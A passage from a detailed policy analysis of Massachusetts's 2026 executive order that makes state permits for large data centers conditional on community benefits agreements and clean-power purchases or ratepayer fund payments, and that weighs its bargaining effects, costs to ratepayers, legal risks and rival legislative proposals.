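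The example's least certain assumption is that the town has to sign. OEJE might instead accept an agreement signed by a coalition of local groups. If a coalition would sign for $5 million, the developer has no reason to pay the town $20 million. The groups that bear the least harm can settle for the least money, so a developer has a reason to seek them out. The host community's bargaining power therefore depends heavily on how strict OEJE is about who represents the community.

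### Casinos and cannabis

Massachusetts has required host community agreements before, for casinos and cannabis businesses. These are only analogies, because the legislature wrote both requirements into law and named the city or town as the party that signs.

Under the Expanded Gaming Act of 2011, a company that wanted a casino license had to sign an agreement with the host community and then win a binding local referendum. In 2013, voters in West Springfield, Palmer, Milford and East Boston rejected casinos after local officials had signed agreements. If the officials' signatures had been enough, as they may be under the order, all four proposals would have won local approval.

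Casino developers also had fewer alternatives than data center developers do. The law allowed at most three resort casinos, one in each region of the state, so companies competed for licenses they could use only in Massachusetts. Still, after the East Boston vote, the Suffolk Downs racetrack was able to move its proposed casino to the part of its land in Revere. Voters there approved it, but the state later chose a rival project in Everett.

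Cannabis is the less encouraging precedent. Under a 2017 law, a marijuana business needed an agreement with its host community to get a state license, but local voters did not have to approve the particular business in a referendum. The law capped the community's impact fee at 3 percent of gross sales and required the fee to be reasonably related to the costs the business caused. Many municipalities charged the full 3 percent without showing those costs, and some businesses sued.

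The power to withhold a signature also led to corruption. In 2021 a federal jury convicted Jasiel Correia, the former mayor of Fall River, of extorting money from marijuana companies that needed his letter of approval. In 2022 the legislature gave the state's Cannabis Control Commission the power to review agreements, required municipalities to document the costs behind their fees, and barred the fees after a business's eighth year of operation.

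OEJE's review gives data center agreements some of this oversight from the start. But the public summaries of the order mention no cap on payments and no rule that payments must match documented costs. A town in a strong bargaining position could ask for far more than would cover the harm it suffers, as in the $60 million case above. People would disagree about whether that is a fair share of the profits or extortion. OEJE calls for benefits to be proportionate, which gives it some basis for objecting to such a demand.

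When a coalition of several groups can sign an agreement, corruption is less of a risk in one respect, because no mayor controls the signature alone. But coalitions also create a risk that the head of a private group will take a developer's money in return for support, and private groups generally don't have to follow the public records and ethics rules that bind city officials. Publishing every payment under an agreement would help with both risks.

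### Poorer and less experienced towns

The bargaining example suggests the towns that need money most will get the worst terms. OEJE acknowledges in its standards that municipalities with few resources often lack the political and economic power to secure good benefits, and it says that low-income communities should not receive significantly less than wealthier ones.

Developers and towns can also have unequal experience, since a large developer may have negotiated many of these deals while most towns are on their first. Even officials who had worked with data centers for years told the Federation of American Scientists that they had learned about community benefits agreements only in the previous six months. Secrecy makes it harder for towns to catch up. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026) says developers and local officials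 often negotiate behind closed doors under non-disclosure agreements. The order bans those agreements only for state agencies.

Towns can get some help with negotiating. The Federation used public records requests to obtain agreements that were hard to find, and its guide compares ten signed deals, so a town can check whether an offer is unusually low. OEJE offers assistance with negotiations, and the state's municipal guidance should provide more help. Developers can also cover some of the cost of taking part, but if a developer pays for the community's lawyer, the community should choose the lawyer.

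The strongest protection would be for OEJE to reject agreements that give a poor town much less than a rich one would get for a similar project. That would be a hard decision, because the town might want the deal and the developer might leave if OEJE insisted on better terms. In the last row of the table, OEJE could push the payment from $17.5 million up toward $30 million, but no higher.

### Neighboring towns

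A data center's diesel exhaust, truck traffic and demand for water can affect neighboring towns. If the data center is near a town line, the host community may collect the taxes and the benefits while people in the next town breathe much of the exhaust.

This can lead to data centers in the wrong places. In the case where the developer has another site and the town settles for $25 million, suppose the center would also do $15 million of harm to the town next door. The total local harm is then $35 million, while the developer gains only $30 million by choosing this site over New Hampshire. Leaving aside any harm in New Hampshire, the developer and the two towns together would be better off if the center were built there. The host town and the developer would still sign, because neither pays for the neighbor's losses.

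OEJE's standards partly cover people in neighboring towns. Their first step includes all affected communities in the area, and they define key stakeholders by whether they are near a project and affected by it, which can include people across a town line. Neighbors can therefore ask to join the talks and complain to OEJE if they are left out, but they have no clear right to an agreement of their own. The casino law went further by requiring applicants to make agreements with "surrounding communities" as well as the host, and the state's rules provided for arbitration when the two sides could not settle. The state could do the same for large data centers.

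### Critics who want more than agreements

On the day Healey signed the order, Paula García, who works on energy justice at the science advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, praised it in *Gov. Healey Data Center Executive Order Can Strengthen Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). But she argued that the state should still require cumulative impact analyses for data centers and their sources of electricity. These analyses assess a new project together with the burdens a community already has. The state's draft rules for certain energy projects cover environmental, health and socioeconomic burdens, according to Epsilon Associates' *New draft cumulative impact analysis regulations released* (2025).

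This would fill a gap, because a data center's generators could meet their own emissions limits while worsening the overall air in a neighborhood that already has a highway, a waste plant and high asthma rates. Before the order, Mendes and Bejjani (2026) argued in *Massachusetts must put communities before data center profits* that the harm from polluting facilities falls too often on working-class residents and people of color.

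Residents could ask a developer to pay for a cumulative study during negotiations, and MEPA review, where it applies, may address some of the same questions. Neither fully replaces the analysis García wants. A developer has usually chosen a site by the time it negotiates benefits, and an analysis is most useful while the project could still be built somewhere else. García also called for "substantive" community benefits agreements, so she sees the analysis and the agreements as working together.

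Dwaign Tyndal, in *AI data centers are coming for Massachusetts* (2026), called the order an important first step but wanted the state to end its tax exemptions for data centers and pause new development. Each community benefits agreement settles the terms for one data center, and the parties don't have to consider how many data centers the state's grid and climate targets can support. A pause would address that question in a way agreements can't, but it would also stop projects that a community wants. Healey prefers rules to a moratorium.

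The tax exemption also affects the bargaining. If it made a project worth $20 million more to a developer, a town in a strong position could ask for part of it. The town would then be collecting money the state had given up in taxes, and residents of every other town would share the cost. The exemption remains in state law, so Healey or a later governor could reopen it to applicants.

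## The clean energy requirement and the Ratepayer Protection Fund

To get a state permit under the order, a developer must have a signed community benefits agreement, and the project must conform with the Framework. Separately, under Section 5, MassDEP must require large data centers to either buy new clean electricity or pay into a fund for ratepayers. A town can't waive the Framework or Section 5 requirements, so a data center that residents want could still fail to get its permits.

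### The Framework's eight headings

Under each heading, the Framework gives the result the state wants and then lists ways to reach it, usually introduced by "for example".

| Heading | Expected result | Examples of how to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Energy supply | The center supplies or buys its own energy without worsening prices, supply or emissions | Fund clean generation for 100 percent of demand |
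| 2. Efficiency and flexibility | The center does not add to stress on the grid | Cut use when the grid is strained; install solar and storage |
| 3. Air quality and health | Nearby communities breathe no more harmful pollution than before | Replace diesel backup where feasible |
| 4. Water | Nobody faces scarcity or higher costs because of the center | Recycle cooling water; pay for upgrades |
| 5. Labor | Projects with public incentives provide good jobs and training | Sign project labor agreements; fund apprenticeships |
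| 6. Community benefit | Communities share in the value and have a meaningful role | Start outreach early; sign a community benefits agreement |
| 7. Local economy | Benefits last beyond construction | Use Massachusetts suppliers; avoid land with other priority uses |
| 8. Transparency | Officials and residents get the information they need | Publish power and water use, with independent checks |

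The middle column is firmer than the right-hand one, but most of it still lists what a data center "should" do. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts was stricter in its June announcement, where it said developers "must" fund the full cost of their energy infrastructure and clean supply. The Framework comes closest to that in its opening list, which has the project bear the full cost of its energy and shift none of it to other customers.

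### How an agency could judge conformance

The state did not write the Framework as a permit test, and its air quality section would be hard to apply as one. Under that heading, host and neighboring communities "should not experience increased exposure to harmful air pollutants", and data centers should "minimize or mitigate" air pollution. A 60 MW center with diesel backup would fail the first standard as soon as it ran a generator for maintenance, but it could meet the second by using cleaner engines and running them rarely. *What is Massachusetts Doing About Data Centers?*, by the Green Energy Consumers Alliance, points out that the Framework does not rule out fossil fuel backup, which suggests that the state intended the second standard to apply.

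A sensible approach is for an agency to treat the results as binding and the examples as options. A developer that couldn't recycle its cooling water could then pay for a new well, as long as other users had enough water at the same price. The agency could instead require every item in the right-hand column, but few projects would pass, and phrases like "where feasible" suggest that the state did not intend this. Accepting any written account of how the developer had considered each heading would let almost every project through.

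The order gives some support to this reading. The Framework lists community benefits agreements and clean energy for all of a center's demand only as examples, but the order requires each separately. Separate requirements would have been unnecessary if every example were already binding.

Some of the results are still outside the permitting agencies' expertise. MassDEP, for instance, does not normally forecast whether a new customer will raise wholesale electricity prices. The Framework leaves much of the work on energy costs to the Department of Public Utilities (DPU), which regulates utility rates, and acknowledges that some of its aims need new legislation. A developer will probably submit a document that covers the eight headings, and the agency will negotiate over the weakest parts.

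### Section 5: buy new clean power or pay

Section 5 makes the Framework's first heading measurable. According to Pierce Atwood, MassDEP must write protocols requiring covered projects (those above 25 MW) to procure enough "incremental new" clean generation to meet their annual electricity consumption. The generation must be eligible under the state's Clean Energy Standard. A data center that falls short makes an alternative compliance payment into a Ratepayer Protection Fund, which the state will use to reduce electricity supply costs for all ratepayers.

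The Clean Energy Standard already applies to companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses. They must get a rising share of their supply from clean sources and prove it with certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of clean generation. MassDEP's *310 CMR 7.75* (2026), a guide to the standard, explains that wind and solar qualify, along with other sources that are clean enough and recent enough. A supplier without enough certificates pays a fee for each missing certificate.

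The order puts a similar duty on the data center itself, covering all of its electricity rather than a share. This matters where a city-owned utility sells the power, because the Clean Energy Standard exempts those utilities, while Pierce Atwood mentions no such exemption for data centers. It is less clear whether a center that buys from an ordinary supplier gets credit for the clean power the supplier must already provide. If it does, the center might need new generation for only part of its demand.

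"Incremental new" may be the most important phrase in Section 5. If a data center buys certificates from a wind farm that opened in 2015, it can claim to run on clean energy, but the region has no more clean power than before, and other customers can no longer claim the wind farm's power. The center adds supply only if its money gets a new plant built. MassDEP will have to decide how recent a plant must be, and whether the developer has to show that the plant would not exist without its contract. The agency has already considered ways to make the ordinary standard produce additional projects, and Acadia Center (2024), a clean energy group, commented on those options.

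The New England Clean Energy Connect, a transmission line that brings hydropower from Quebec, began delivering certificates under Massachusetts contracts in January 2026. By October it had delivered about 6.6 million, while MassDEP estimates that suppliers need only about 2.6 million from the line for the whole year. Suppliers can save a limited number for later, but about 3.2 million will go unused, enough to match the yearly consumption of four 100 MW data centers on paper. If MassDEP adopted a loose definition that let developers use these certificates, the centers would comply immediately without anyone building a new plant.

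### What the payment could cost

As far as public records show, MassDEP had not set the data center payment by early December 2026, ahead of its December 31 deadline. The agency's November guide gives rates only for electricity suppliers. Their rate under the Clean Energy Standard, $35 per MWh since 2022, can serve as an illustration, but MassDEP can choose a different rate for data centers.

Suppose a 100 MW center runs at 80 percent of its maximum on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it would use:

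100 MW × 0.80 × 8,760 hours = 700,800 MWh

If the center bought no new clean power and paid the suppliers' rate on all of it, it would owe:

700,800 MWh × $35 = about $24.5 million a year

At the state's average commercial price of 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, the center's electricity would cost $168 million a year, so the payment would add about 15 percent. At the same load factor, the 900 MW campus proposed for Sutton would owe about $221 million a year.

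Healey promised at the signing that ratepayers would get back all the money the state collects this way, the Greenfield Recorder reported. The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources (DOER) puts total retail electricity sales in 2025 at 44.8 million megawatt-hours. Spread evenly over those sales, $24.5 million comes to about 55 cents per megawatt-hour. A home that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month would save about $4 a year.

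### How a data center raises other customers' bills

Whether $4 is enough depends on how much the data center raises that home's bill. It can raise the bill through energy prices, capacity prices and the cost of the grid.

**Energy prices.** A data center can raise the price of energy only slightly and still cost other customers more than it pays for its own energy. This is because the most expensive plant needed at a given moment generally sets the price for everyone in New England's wholesale market. As a hypothetical example, suppose the region needs 15,000 MW and the price is $60 per MWh. A new data center adds 100 MW, which requires a plant that charges $61. The other customers now pay an extra $15,000 for that hour, while the data center pays $6,100 for its energy. Long-term contracts delay or soften the effect on bills.

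**Capacity prices.** Customers also pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The clearest evidence that data centers can raise this cost comes from PJM, the grid operator for a region that stretches from Delaware to Chicago. PJM's capacity price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning June 2024 to about $270 the next year and $329 the year after. A home that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak would see its yearly cost rise from about $21 to $240 if its supplier passed on the full amount. Plant closures and changes to the market's rules caused part of the rise, but the Green Energy Consumers Alliance says that new data center load has raised prices in PJM by tens of billions of dollars.

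**Grid upgrades.** A large data center may need a new substation or transmission line. Suppose a utility spends $80 million on equipment and plans to recover the cost evenly over 40 years, but the data center closes after ten. Other customers could have to pay the remaining $60 million. The DPU can prevent this by making the data center pay in advance or guarantee a minimum payment for many years. The Framework calls for the DPU to protect ratepayers from such costs and for developers to disclose whether they have requested more than one grid connection. Otherwise, if a developer applies in three places but builds in only one, utilities may plan for demand that doesn't materialize.

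Massachusetts has too few large data centers for them to have caused a rise like PJM's, and the State of Maine's *Executive Order 5* (2026) cites forecasts of limited large-scale development in New England. State Senator Vanna Howard of Lowell said in a floor speech that electric bills had risen more than 50 percent for some residents near the city's data center, the Greenfield Recorder reported. The center is unlikely to have caused much of that increase, because its effect on wholesale prices would be spread across New England and Baxtel's figures show no growth in the state's total data center load since 2022. *Massachusetts Needs to Stop Debating and Address the Energy Affordability Crisis Now* (García, 2026) also reports that electricity costs have risen more than 40 percent across the state. Local grid costs could still have added something in Lowell.

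The risk comes from future projects, and the Fund may not cover it. The 100 MW center in the example would increase the state's electricity use by about 1.6 percent. If that raised the average price by more than 55 cents per MWh, or about 0.2 percent of the commercial price, other customers would lose more than they got back at the $35 rate. Customers in New Hampshire and Maine would also face the higher wholesale prices but would presumably get nothing from a Massachusetts fund.

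The US House addressed the same problem on September 16, 2026, eight days after Healey signed the order, when it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 to 3. The bill aims to keep the potential costs of data centers off Americans' electricity bills, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*. Rep. Lori Trahan, whose district includes Lowell, supported it, as her office announced in *Trahan Votes to Protect Ratepayers from Data Center Price Hikes* (2026). The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

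### Clean power over a year and power at the peak

A data center could meet Section 5 and still raise bills and emissions, because the rule uses annual electricity totals. Suppose the 100 MW center pays for new solar farms. If the panels produce 16 percent of their maximum output on average, the center needs 500 MW of them to generate 700,800 MWh a year. At noon on a sunny day in May, the farms might produce 500 MW while the center uses only 80 MW. At six o'clock on a January evening, the farms would produce nothing, and the center would still draw at least 80 MW, most likely from plants burning gas or oil.

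The surplus in May offsets the shortfall in January in the yearly total, but the region still needs enough plants and power lines to meet demand on a January evening, when energy tends to be expensive. A yearly rule is therefore better at adding clean energy than at protecting customers from the cost of peak demand.

MassDEP could require clean supply in the same hours as the center's demand, but that would go further than the yearly match in Pierce Atwood's summary. The agency has at least considered the issue before, since Acadia Center's 2024 comments also covered options for delivering clean energy "when it is needed". A separate Massachusetts rule for peak hours, the Clean Peak Energy Standard, requires electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their supply from clean peak resources, according to Massachusetts DOER's *Notice of Public Comment and Hearing* (2026). This helps, but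 a minimum share is much less than a data center's full demand.

Batteries could cover part of the gap. A 320 MWh battery would run the example center for four hours, long enough to get through many evening peaks but not a cold, cloudy week. The center could also postpone some of its computing. It could often delay training an AI model for a few hours, but not running a hospital's records system. Both methods appear in the Framework's second heading, but only as examples.

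### A fee or a barrier

A developer also has to find new clean power to buy. The 500 MW of solar in the example would cover about 2,500 acres, or four square miles, at five acres per megawatt. The Sutton campus would need nine times as much. The Framework accepts plants outside Massachusetts if they can deliver into the New England grid, but other buyers will want the same power. According to the State of Maine's order, demand is expected to grow substantially through 2050 as the region electrifies.

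Clean electricity has already been in short supply. From 2021 to 2024, electricity suppliers met between 1.7 and 1.9 million MWh a year of their Clean Energy Standard obligations by paying the fee, MassDEP's guide shows. The 2024 amount is more than two and a half times what the example center would use. RTO Insider's *Clean Peak Standard (CPS)* links a "massive influx" of compliance payments under the state's clean electricity rules to the growing difficulty of developing projects in New England. The Quebec line has since ended the shortage for suppliers under the main standard, but it doesn't help a data center that must find power from a new source. Offshore wind could produce a lot of new power, including on winter evenings, but President Trump's campaign against the technology has put development at risk, Ryan and Chediak reported.

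Developers' responses will depend on the payment rate. Suppose new clean power costs a developer $50 per MWh more than ordinary power. At a rate of $35, paying the fee is cheaper, and Section 5 becomes a tax on data centers. At $70, the developer would rather buy clean power if it can find any. At $140, a developer that can't find clean power might build in another state. Massachusetts uses only the first rate in this table today.

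| Payment per MWh | Yearly cost to the 100 MW center | Increase over a 24-cent power price | Yearly saving for the example home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $35 | $24.5 million | 15% | $4 |
| $70 | $49.1 million | 29% | $8 |
| $140 | $98.1 million | 58% | $16 |

The Framework could make Section 5 a bigger barrier than the fee alone. Its first heading suggests a ratepayer protection fund for the "timing gaps" between a data center's opening and the completion of its clean power plants. A developer that paid for three years while a wind farm was built would fit that description, but if a developer planned to pay forever, MassDEP could reasonably find that the project didn't conform and withhold the permit. If MassDEP instead treats payment as full compliance, any developer with enough money can skip the clean power. Ryan and Chediak wrote that the clean energy mandate appears to be unique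 among the states, so MassDEP has no close model to follow.

MassDEP decides on permits before a data center opens, but nobody knows the center's annual consumption until it has run for a year. To collect the payment in year five, the agency would probably need to write the obligation into the permit or have some other legal power to enforce it.

The order sends data centers' compliance payments to ratepayers. Under the state's renewable energy rules, suppliers make their payments to the Massachusetts Clean Energy Center, a state agency that supports clean energy. A House energy bill filed in February 2026 would return at least 70 percent of payments under the existing standards to ratepayers (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026). Lawmakers have until January 5 to agree on a final energy bill, according to Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill*.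 Returning all the money gives customers the most relief now but leaves none of it for new plants. If data centers mostly pay the fee, the shortage of clean power that led them to pay it will continue, and their demand will keep pushing prices up.

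## The legal limits of the order and the bill before the legislature

No statute requires a data center to have a community benefits agreement, so MassDEP's clean power rules and the order's permit conditions both depend on Healey's authority as governor. That authority is strong when she tells agencies how to use discretion they already have, but much weaker when she tells them to refuse a project that meets every legal standard. The energy bill now before the legislature would probably not fix this weakness, since its main data center provision deals with tax breaks rather than permits.

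### What a governor can order

The only legal authority the order cites is the article of the state constitution that creates the office of governor. A governor appoints many of the people who run state agencies and can tell them what to prioritize and how to use their judgment. But the constitution bars the executive branch from exercising legislative power, so an executive order can't give an agency powers that the legislature withheld or take away a right that a statute gives to an applicant.

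When someone challenges a governor's action, Massachusetts courts usually look for a statute that supports it. In *Desrosiers v. Governor* (2020), the Supreme Judicial Court (SJC), the state's highest court, upheld Governor Charlie Baker's COVID-19 restrictions because the Civil Defense Act gave him emergency powers. Healey's order does not rest on an emergency, so that decision provides very little support for it.

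Baker had less success with a ban on vaping products in 2019. A Superior Court judge found that the administration had probably broken the state's rulemaking law, and gave it a week to reissue the ban on nicotine products as an emergency regulation. The judge objected mainly to the procedure, and an agency can fix a procedural mistake.

The most encouraging precedent for Healey is *New England Power Generators Association v. Department of Environmental Protection* (2018). In 2016, Baker's Executive Order No. 569 told MassDEP to write new limits on greenhouse gas emissions. MassDEP held hearings and adopted the limits as regulations. Power plant owners sued, and the SJC upheld the limits for power plants because the state's 2008 climate law gave MassDEP the authority to set them. The executive order only directed MassDEP to use that authority. Section 6 of Healey's order, on data centers'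 emissions, relies on the same climate law, but Section 1, the permit rule, has no such obvious basis.

Pierce Atwood notes that the order can't amend existing law and objects that it also can't "circumvent the appropriate legislative or regulatory process". The firm cites Section 14, under which nothing in the order requires an agency to act inconsistently with state or federal law. In the Framework, the Healey-Driscoll Administration similarly tells agencies to carry out its guidance "as authorized by and consistent with current state law". It concedes that some areas need new legislation but doesn't identify them.

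### If a refused developer sued

Suppose a developer applies for an air permit for the backup generators at a 60 MW data center. The generators meet every emissions limit, but nobody in the town will sign a community benefits agreement, so MassDEP refuses the permit. The developer could appeal within the agency and then in Superior Court, which can set aside a decision that exceeds the agency's statutory authority.

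The developer would mainly argue that MassDEP must decide a permit on the criteria in its statutes and regulations. The legislature gave it power over air quality to prevent pollution, and a contract with the neighbors does not reduce a generator's emissions. In *Engie Gas & LNG v. Department of Public Utilities* (2016), the SJC stopped a state plan to let electric companies charge customers for gas pipeline capacity. The state thought the plan would lower energy prices, but the court stopped it because the legislature had not authorized it.

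The developer could also argue that MassDEP had skipped rulemaking. The SJC held in *Royce v. Commissioner of Correction* (1983) that an agency must follow its own regulations while they are in force. An agency must give public notice and take comments to change them. State law defines a regulation broadly, as a requirement that an agency applies generally and in the future, and a policy of refusing air permits when there is no agreement fits that definition well. The state could reply that the governor made the rule and that the rulemaking law does not treat the governor as an agency. But a judge might not accept that argument, because MassDEP would be refusing the permit.

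The state would probably rely on Section 14. Its lawyers could argue that if the order never requires an agency to break the law, Section 1 applies only where the law allows the agency to refuse. This argument would protect the order as a whole but concede the developer's case wherever the law does not allow MassDEP to refuse.

MassDEP often has more discretion than the developer admits. The Water Management Act requires the agency to consider a broad set of factors, including other water users and economic development. MEPA requires agencies to use all practicable means to limit environmental damage, and to consider greenhouse gas emissions when they issue permits. Massachusetts courts also tend to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute it administers.

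The strength of this reply depends on what the agreement contains. MassDEP could plausibly connect an air permit to a promise to test generators only on weekday afternoons, or to pay for air monitors at a school. It would struggle to connect the permit to apprenticeships or broadband, even though OEJE's standards treat both as ordinary benefits.

The order will be easier to defend in court once MassDEP amends its regulations, as Section 2 requires. A developer could then argue only that the new regulations go beyond the statute, not that MassDEP skipped rulemaking. Section 2 has no reported deadline, so the developer of a large project such as Sutton's could apply for permits before the agency finishes.

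### Objections under the federal Constitution

A developer could also argue that the state is using a permit to extract money. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency wanted a landowner to pay for work on public wetlands miles from his property in return for a permit. The US Supreme Court held that any money the government demands for a land-use permit must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them.

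This is a real problem because OEJE's standards treat benefits as additional to mitigation. The less closely a benefit relates to the harm the data center does, the harder it is to defend under *Koontz*. The state could answer that it demands no particular sum, that the developer negotiates the terms, and that OEJE wants benefits in proportion to a project's impacts. It could also argue that an air permit is not a land-use permit. A modest agreement would probably survive this challenge more easily than the $60 million payment in the earlier bargaining example, which was three times the harm to the town.

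The other federal objection is to letting private people decide. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a Seattle rule that allowed a home for poor elderly people only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. The neighbors could refuse for selfish reasons, and no official could review their decision. But in *Cusack Co. v. City of Chicago* (1917), the Court had upheld a similar consent rule for billboards, which it regarded as a nuisance that the city could have banned outright.

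Data centers fall between the old people's home in *Roberge* and a billboard. They harm their neighbors, but a city whose zoning allows them by right has decided not to ban them. OEJE's role helps the state's legal case when at least one group will sign, because a public office then decides whether the agreement is good enough. If every group refuses, OEJE has no agreement to review. The order gives a community the most power in that case, which is also where the *Roberge* objection is strongest.

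### What a lawsuit could achieve

A court would probably not hear a developer's challenge until MassDEP had refused a permit or delayed one for a long time. A developer who won might still not get the permit, because the court would usually send the application back to MassDEP for a decision without the unlawful condition.

Suppose the case takes two years and the 60 MW center would have earned $10 million a year. Winning would still cost the developer $20 million in delayed income, plus legal fees, so signing a $5 million agreement would be cheaper. The order could therefore influence developers for years even if its legal basis is doubtful. That influence is weaker in a town that won't sign at any price, because the developer can only sue or leave.

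WHDH's *Healey signs order requiring data centers to receive local approval* (2026) reported that when Healey signed the order, Lowell residents were suing the state to stop the expansion of an existing data center there. A state judge had temporarily blocked the expansion in August. According to Law360's *Mass. Data Center's Expansion Paused For Now*, the judge found that opponents might win because they had not had a full opportunity to be heard. Residents can therefore use procedural law to challenge a permit, just as a developer could use it to challenge a refusal. If OEJE approved an agreement with three friendly groups and ignored everyone else, opponents could try a similar argument, but they would first have to show that the law gave them a right to be heard on the agreement.

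### The Energy Facilities Siting Board

The EFSB can override local governments, which makes it an awkward agency to put in charge of local consent. If a city refuses a permit for a power plant or transmission line that falls under the board's authority, the company can ask the board for a certificate of environmental impact and public interest. The certificate replaces the local and state permits the project still needs. In 2010 the SJC upheld the board's use of this power for the cables of Cape Wind, a proposed offshore wind farm, after a regional commission on Cape Cod had refused to approve them. In 2022 the board granted a certificate for an electrical substation in East Boston, a year after more than 80 percent of Boston voters opposed the project in a nonbinding referendum.

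This power covers energy facilities, not data centers. If a town's zoning bans data centers, the board can't make the town accept one. But a large data center may need its own power plant, a new substation or a transmission line, and the town has much less control over those. If a town allowed a data center but refused to let the developer build a 100 MW gas plant beside it, the developer could ask the board to approve the plant anyway.

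The order names the EFSB alongside MassDEP in Section 1, which is meant to prevent this. If the gas plant's permit counts as a permit for the data center, the board cannot approve the plant until the developer has an agreement. The town's refusal would then hold up that approval, unless OEJE accepted an agreement with other groups.

A governor probably cannot bind the board in this way. The legislature created the EFSB as a separate body that decides cases on evidence, somewhat like a court. By statute, the board must weigh the need for reliable energy against cost and environmental harm. A developer could fairly object if members refused a project on the governor's instruction rather than on the evidence. In practice, the board is likely to take the order seriously because the secretary of energy and environmental affairs chairs it and several other members belong to the administration.

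The order also conflicts with a 2024 state law on clean energy, which lets the board give a large project a single permit covering all its state and local approvals. The board has 15 months to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the developer gets the permit by default. The board therefore can't enforce the order by leaving an application undecided while the parties negotiate. If they don't reach an agreement, it would have to reject the project, even though such agreements are otherwise optional for clean energy projects. A data center developer who followed the Framework's advice and built a large solar and battery plant on site could have a better legal argument against the order than one who built only diesel generators.

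### A later governor and the 2026 election

A governor can revoke or replace an executive order by signing another one, without the legislature's approval. Baker did this in 2021, when his Executive Order No. 594 replaced Deval Patrick's 2007 order on energy use in state buildings. Healey can also amend her own order, for example by raising the threshold from 25 MW to 100 MW.

The permit rule in Section 1 is the easiest part of the order to undo until agencies write it into regulations. If MassDEP adopts regulations under the order, a new governor's appointees would have to go through rulemaking again to repeal them. A signed community benefits agreement would also normally remain in force.

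The November 2026 election made an early repeal unlikely because it gave Healey a second term, which runs until January 2031. She won 62 percent of the vote (Ruiz-Macias, 2026, *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms*), although Minogue, who had campaigned on energy costs, raised $16 million to her $5.1 million.

Healey's reelection is weak evidence of what voters think about local consent. She campaigned mainly on her record on the cost of living and her opposition to President Trump, Drysdale (2026) reported in *Democrat Maura Healey wins reelection for governor*. Her reelection gives MassDEP about four years to turn the order into regulations, but a developer planning a campus that will take a decade to build still has to allow for a change of governor before construction ends.

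### Howard's amendment to the energy bill

A statute would be much harder to undo, and it could give agencies authority they may now lack. A large bill on energy costs has the best chance of becoming that statute this session. The House passed its version, H.5175, in February 2026. The Senate Ways and Means Committee proposed a replacement on June 25, the day Healey issued the Framework, and the Senate took it up on July 1 (Massachusetts Legislature, *Amendment S.3143*, 2026). The committee's text is numbered S.3143, and García gives the Senate's version as S.3166.

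During the debate, senators adopted an amendment on the sales and use tax exemption from Vanna Howard of Lowell, who offered the redrafted version with 15 colleagues. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Data Center Tax Credits*, a developer would have to show compliance with state requirements as a condition of "receiving, maintaining or renewing" the tax benefits. Senator Mike Barrett's *Barrett tapped to lead Senate negotiations* (2026) likewise describes the amendment as requiring developers to meet standards on public health, community engagement and energy affordability before they could receive the tax credits.

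*As AI boom reaches Massachusetts*, a news article on Senator John Velis' website, conflicts with this account and attributes a longer list of requirements to Howard's amendment. According to the article, new or expanded centers would have to supply their own clean energy, phase out fossil fuel backup and sign community benefits agreements, and would lose the tax exemption if they did not comply. The article may describe an earlier draft. The redraft's wording and Barrett's summary are better evidence of what the Senate adopted, and both concern tax benefits. Velis called the amendment "a codification of what the governor passed a week before". This is also consistent with an amendment about tax benefits, because the Framework set firm expectations for developers seeking the exemption and softer ones for everyone else.

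The amendment would therefore leave the local consent rule outside statute. A developer who did not want the tax exemption could ignore the amendment, and nobody can currently apply for the exemption. If the bill passed and Healey later reopened the exemption, the state would have a firm legal basis for asking developers to engage with communities, but MassDEP would still have only the executive order to cite when it withheld an air permit.

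### The permit rule the Senate rejected

In July, Howard also proposed a permit rule as an amendment to a separate economic development bill. The amendment, Senate No. 3213, would have barred state and local authorities from issuing or renewing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more unless the centers met a long set of conditions, including a community benefits agreement under OEJE's guidelines.

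It was stricter than the order in several ways. Besides the lower threshold and the inclusion of local permits, it would have required:

- batteries or other new clean sources for 25 percent of backup energy by 2030, 50 percent by 2035 and all of it by 2040, if a developer had first shown that solar and batteries on site would not work
- a cumulative impact analysis of air quality and of the center's energy infrastructure
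- special electricity rates for data centers, with minimum charges and exit fees to protect other customers
- real-time public reporting of emissions and water use, by existing centers as well as new ones

Permits would also have included penalties for breaking "community benefit obligations", up to suspension or revocation. If a developer stopped paying, the state could then have acted instead of leaving the community to sue. But the text let OEJE decide in its guidelines who signs, so it would not have given city councils a veto either.

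The Senate rejected the amendment by voice vote, according to Progressive Mass, an advocacy group that supported it. About six weeks later, Healey imposed a narrower version of the permit rule by executive order.

A developer could use that history in court. When the US Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), it noted that Congress had considered giving the president such a power and declined. The comparison is imperfect because one chamber's voice vote is weak evidence of what the whole legislature wants, and senators may have objected to the clean energy schedule or the electricity rates rather than the agreements. Still, the history makes it harder for the state to argue that lawmakers had already approved the idea.

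### The proposed moratorium

Senator Michael Moore proposed halting large data center projects for about 15 months. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Data Center Moratorium and Coordination Council* would have barred state agencies and municipalities from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centers of 20 MW or more before November 1, 2027. A council of state officials, utilities, environmentalists, unions and others would have studied data centers and reported by October 1, 2027, leaving lawmakers one month to act on its findings before the moratorium expired.

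Unlike Healey's promise, the moratorium would not have let communities say yes to a data center. It would have stopped Sutton from permitting the Kraft Group's campus until at least November 2027.

The Senate rejected Moore's proposal in the energy bill, as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate amendment to the House Bill relative to energy affordability* (2026) shows. He then offered it for the economic development bill, where the Legislature's *Senate amendment to the House Bill relative to economic development* (2026) lists it as withdrawn. Thirteen of the 40 senators had signed on, News From The States reported, but Senate leaders told Moore they did not support a moratorium.

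| Measure | Size of center | What a developer could lose | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order No. 658 | More than 25 MW | State permits | In force |
| Howard's energy bill amendment | Any center seeking the tax exemption | The exemption | Adopted by the Senate; in negotiation with the House |
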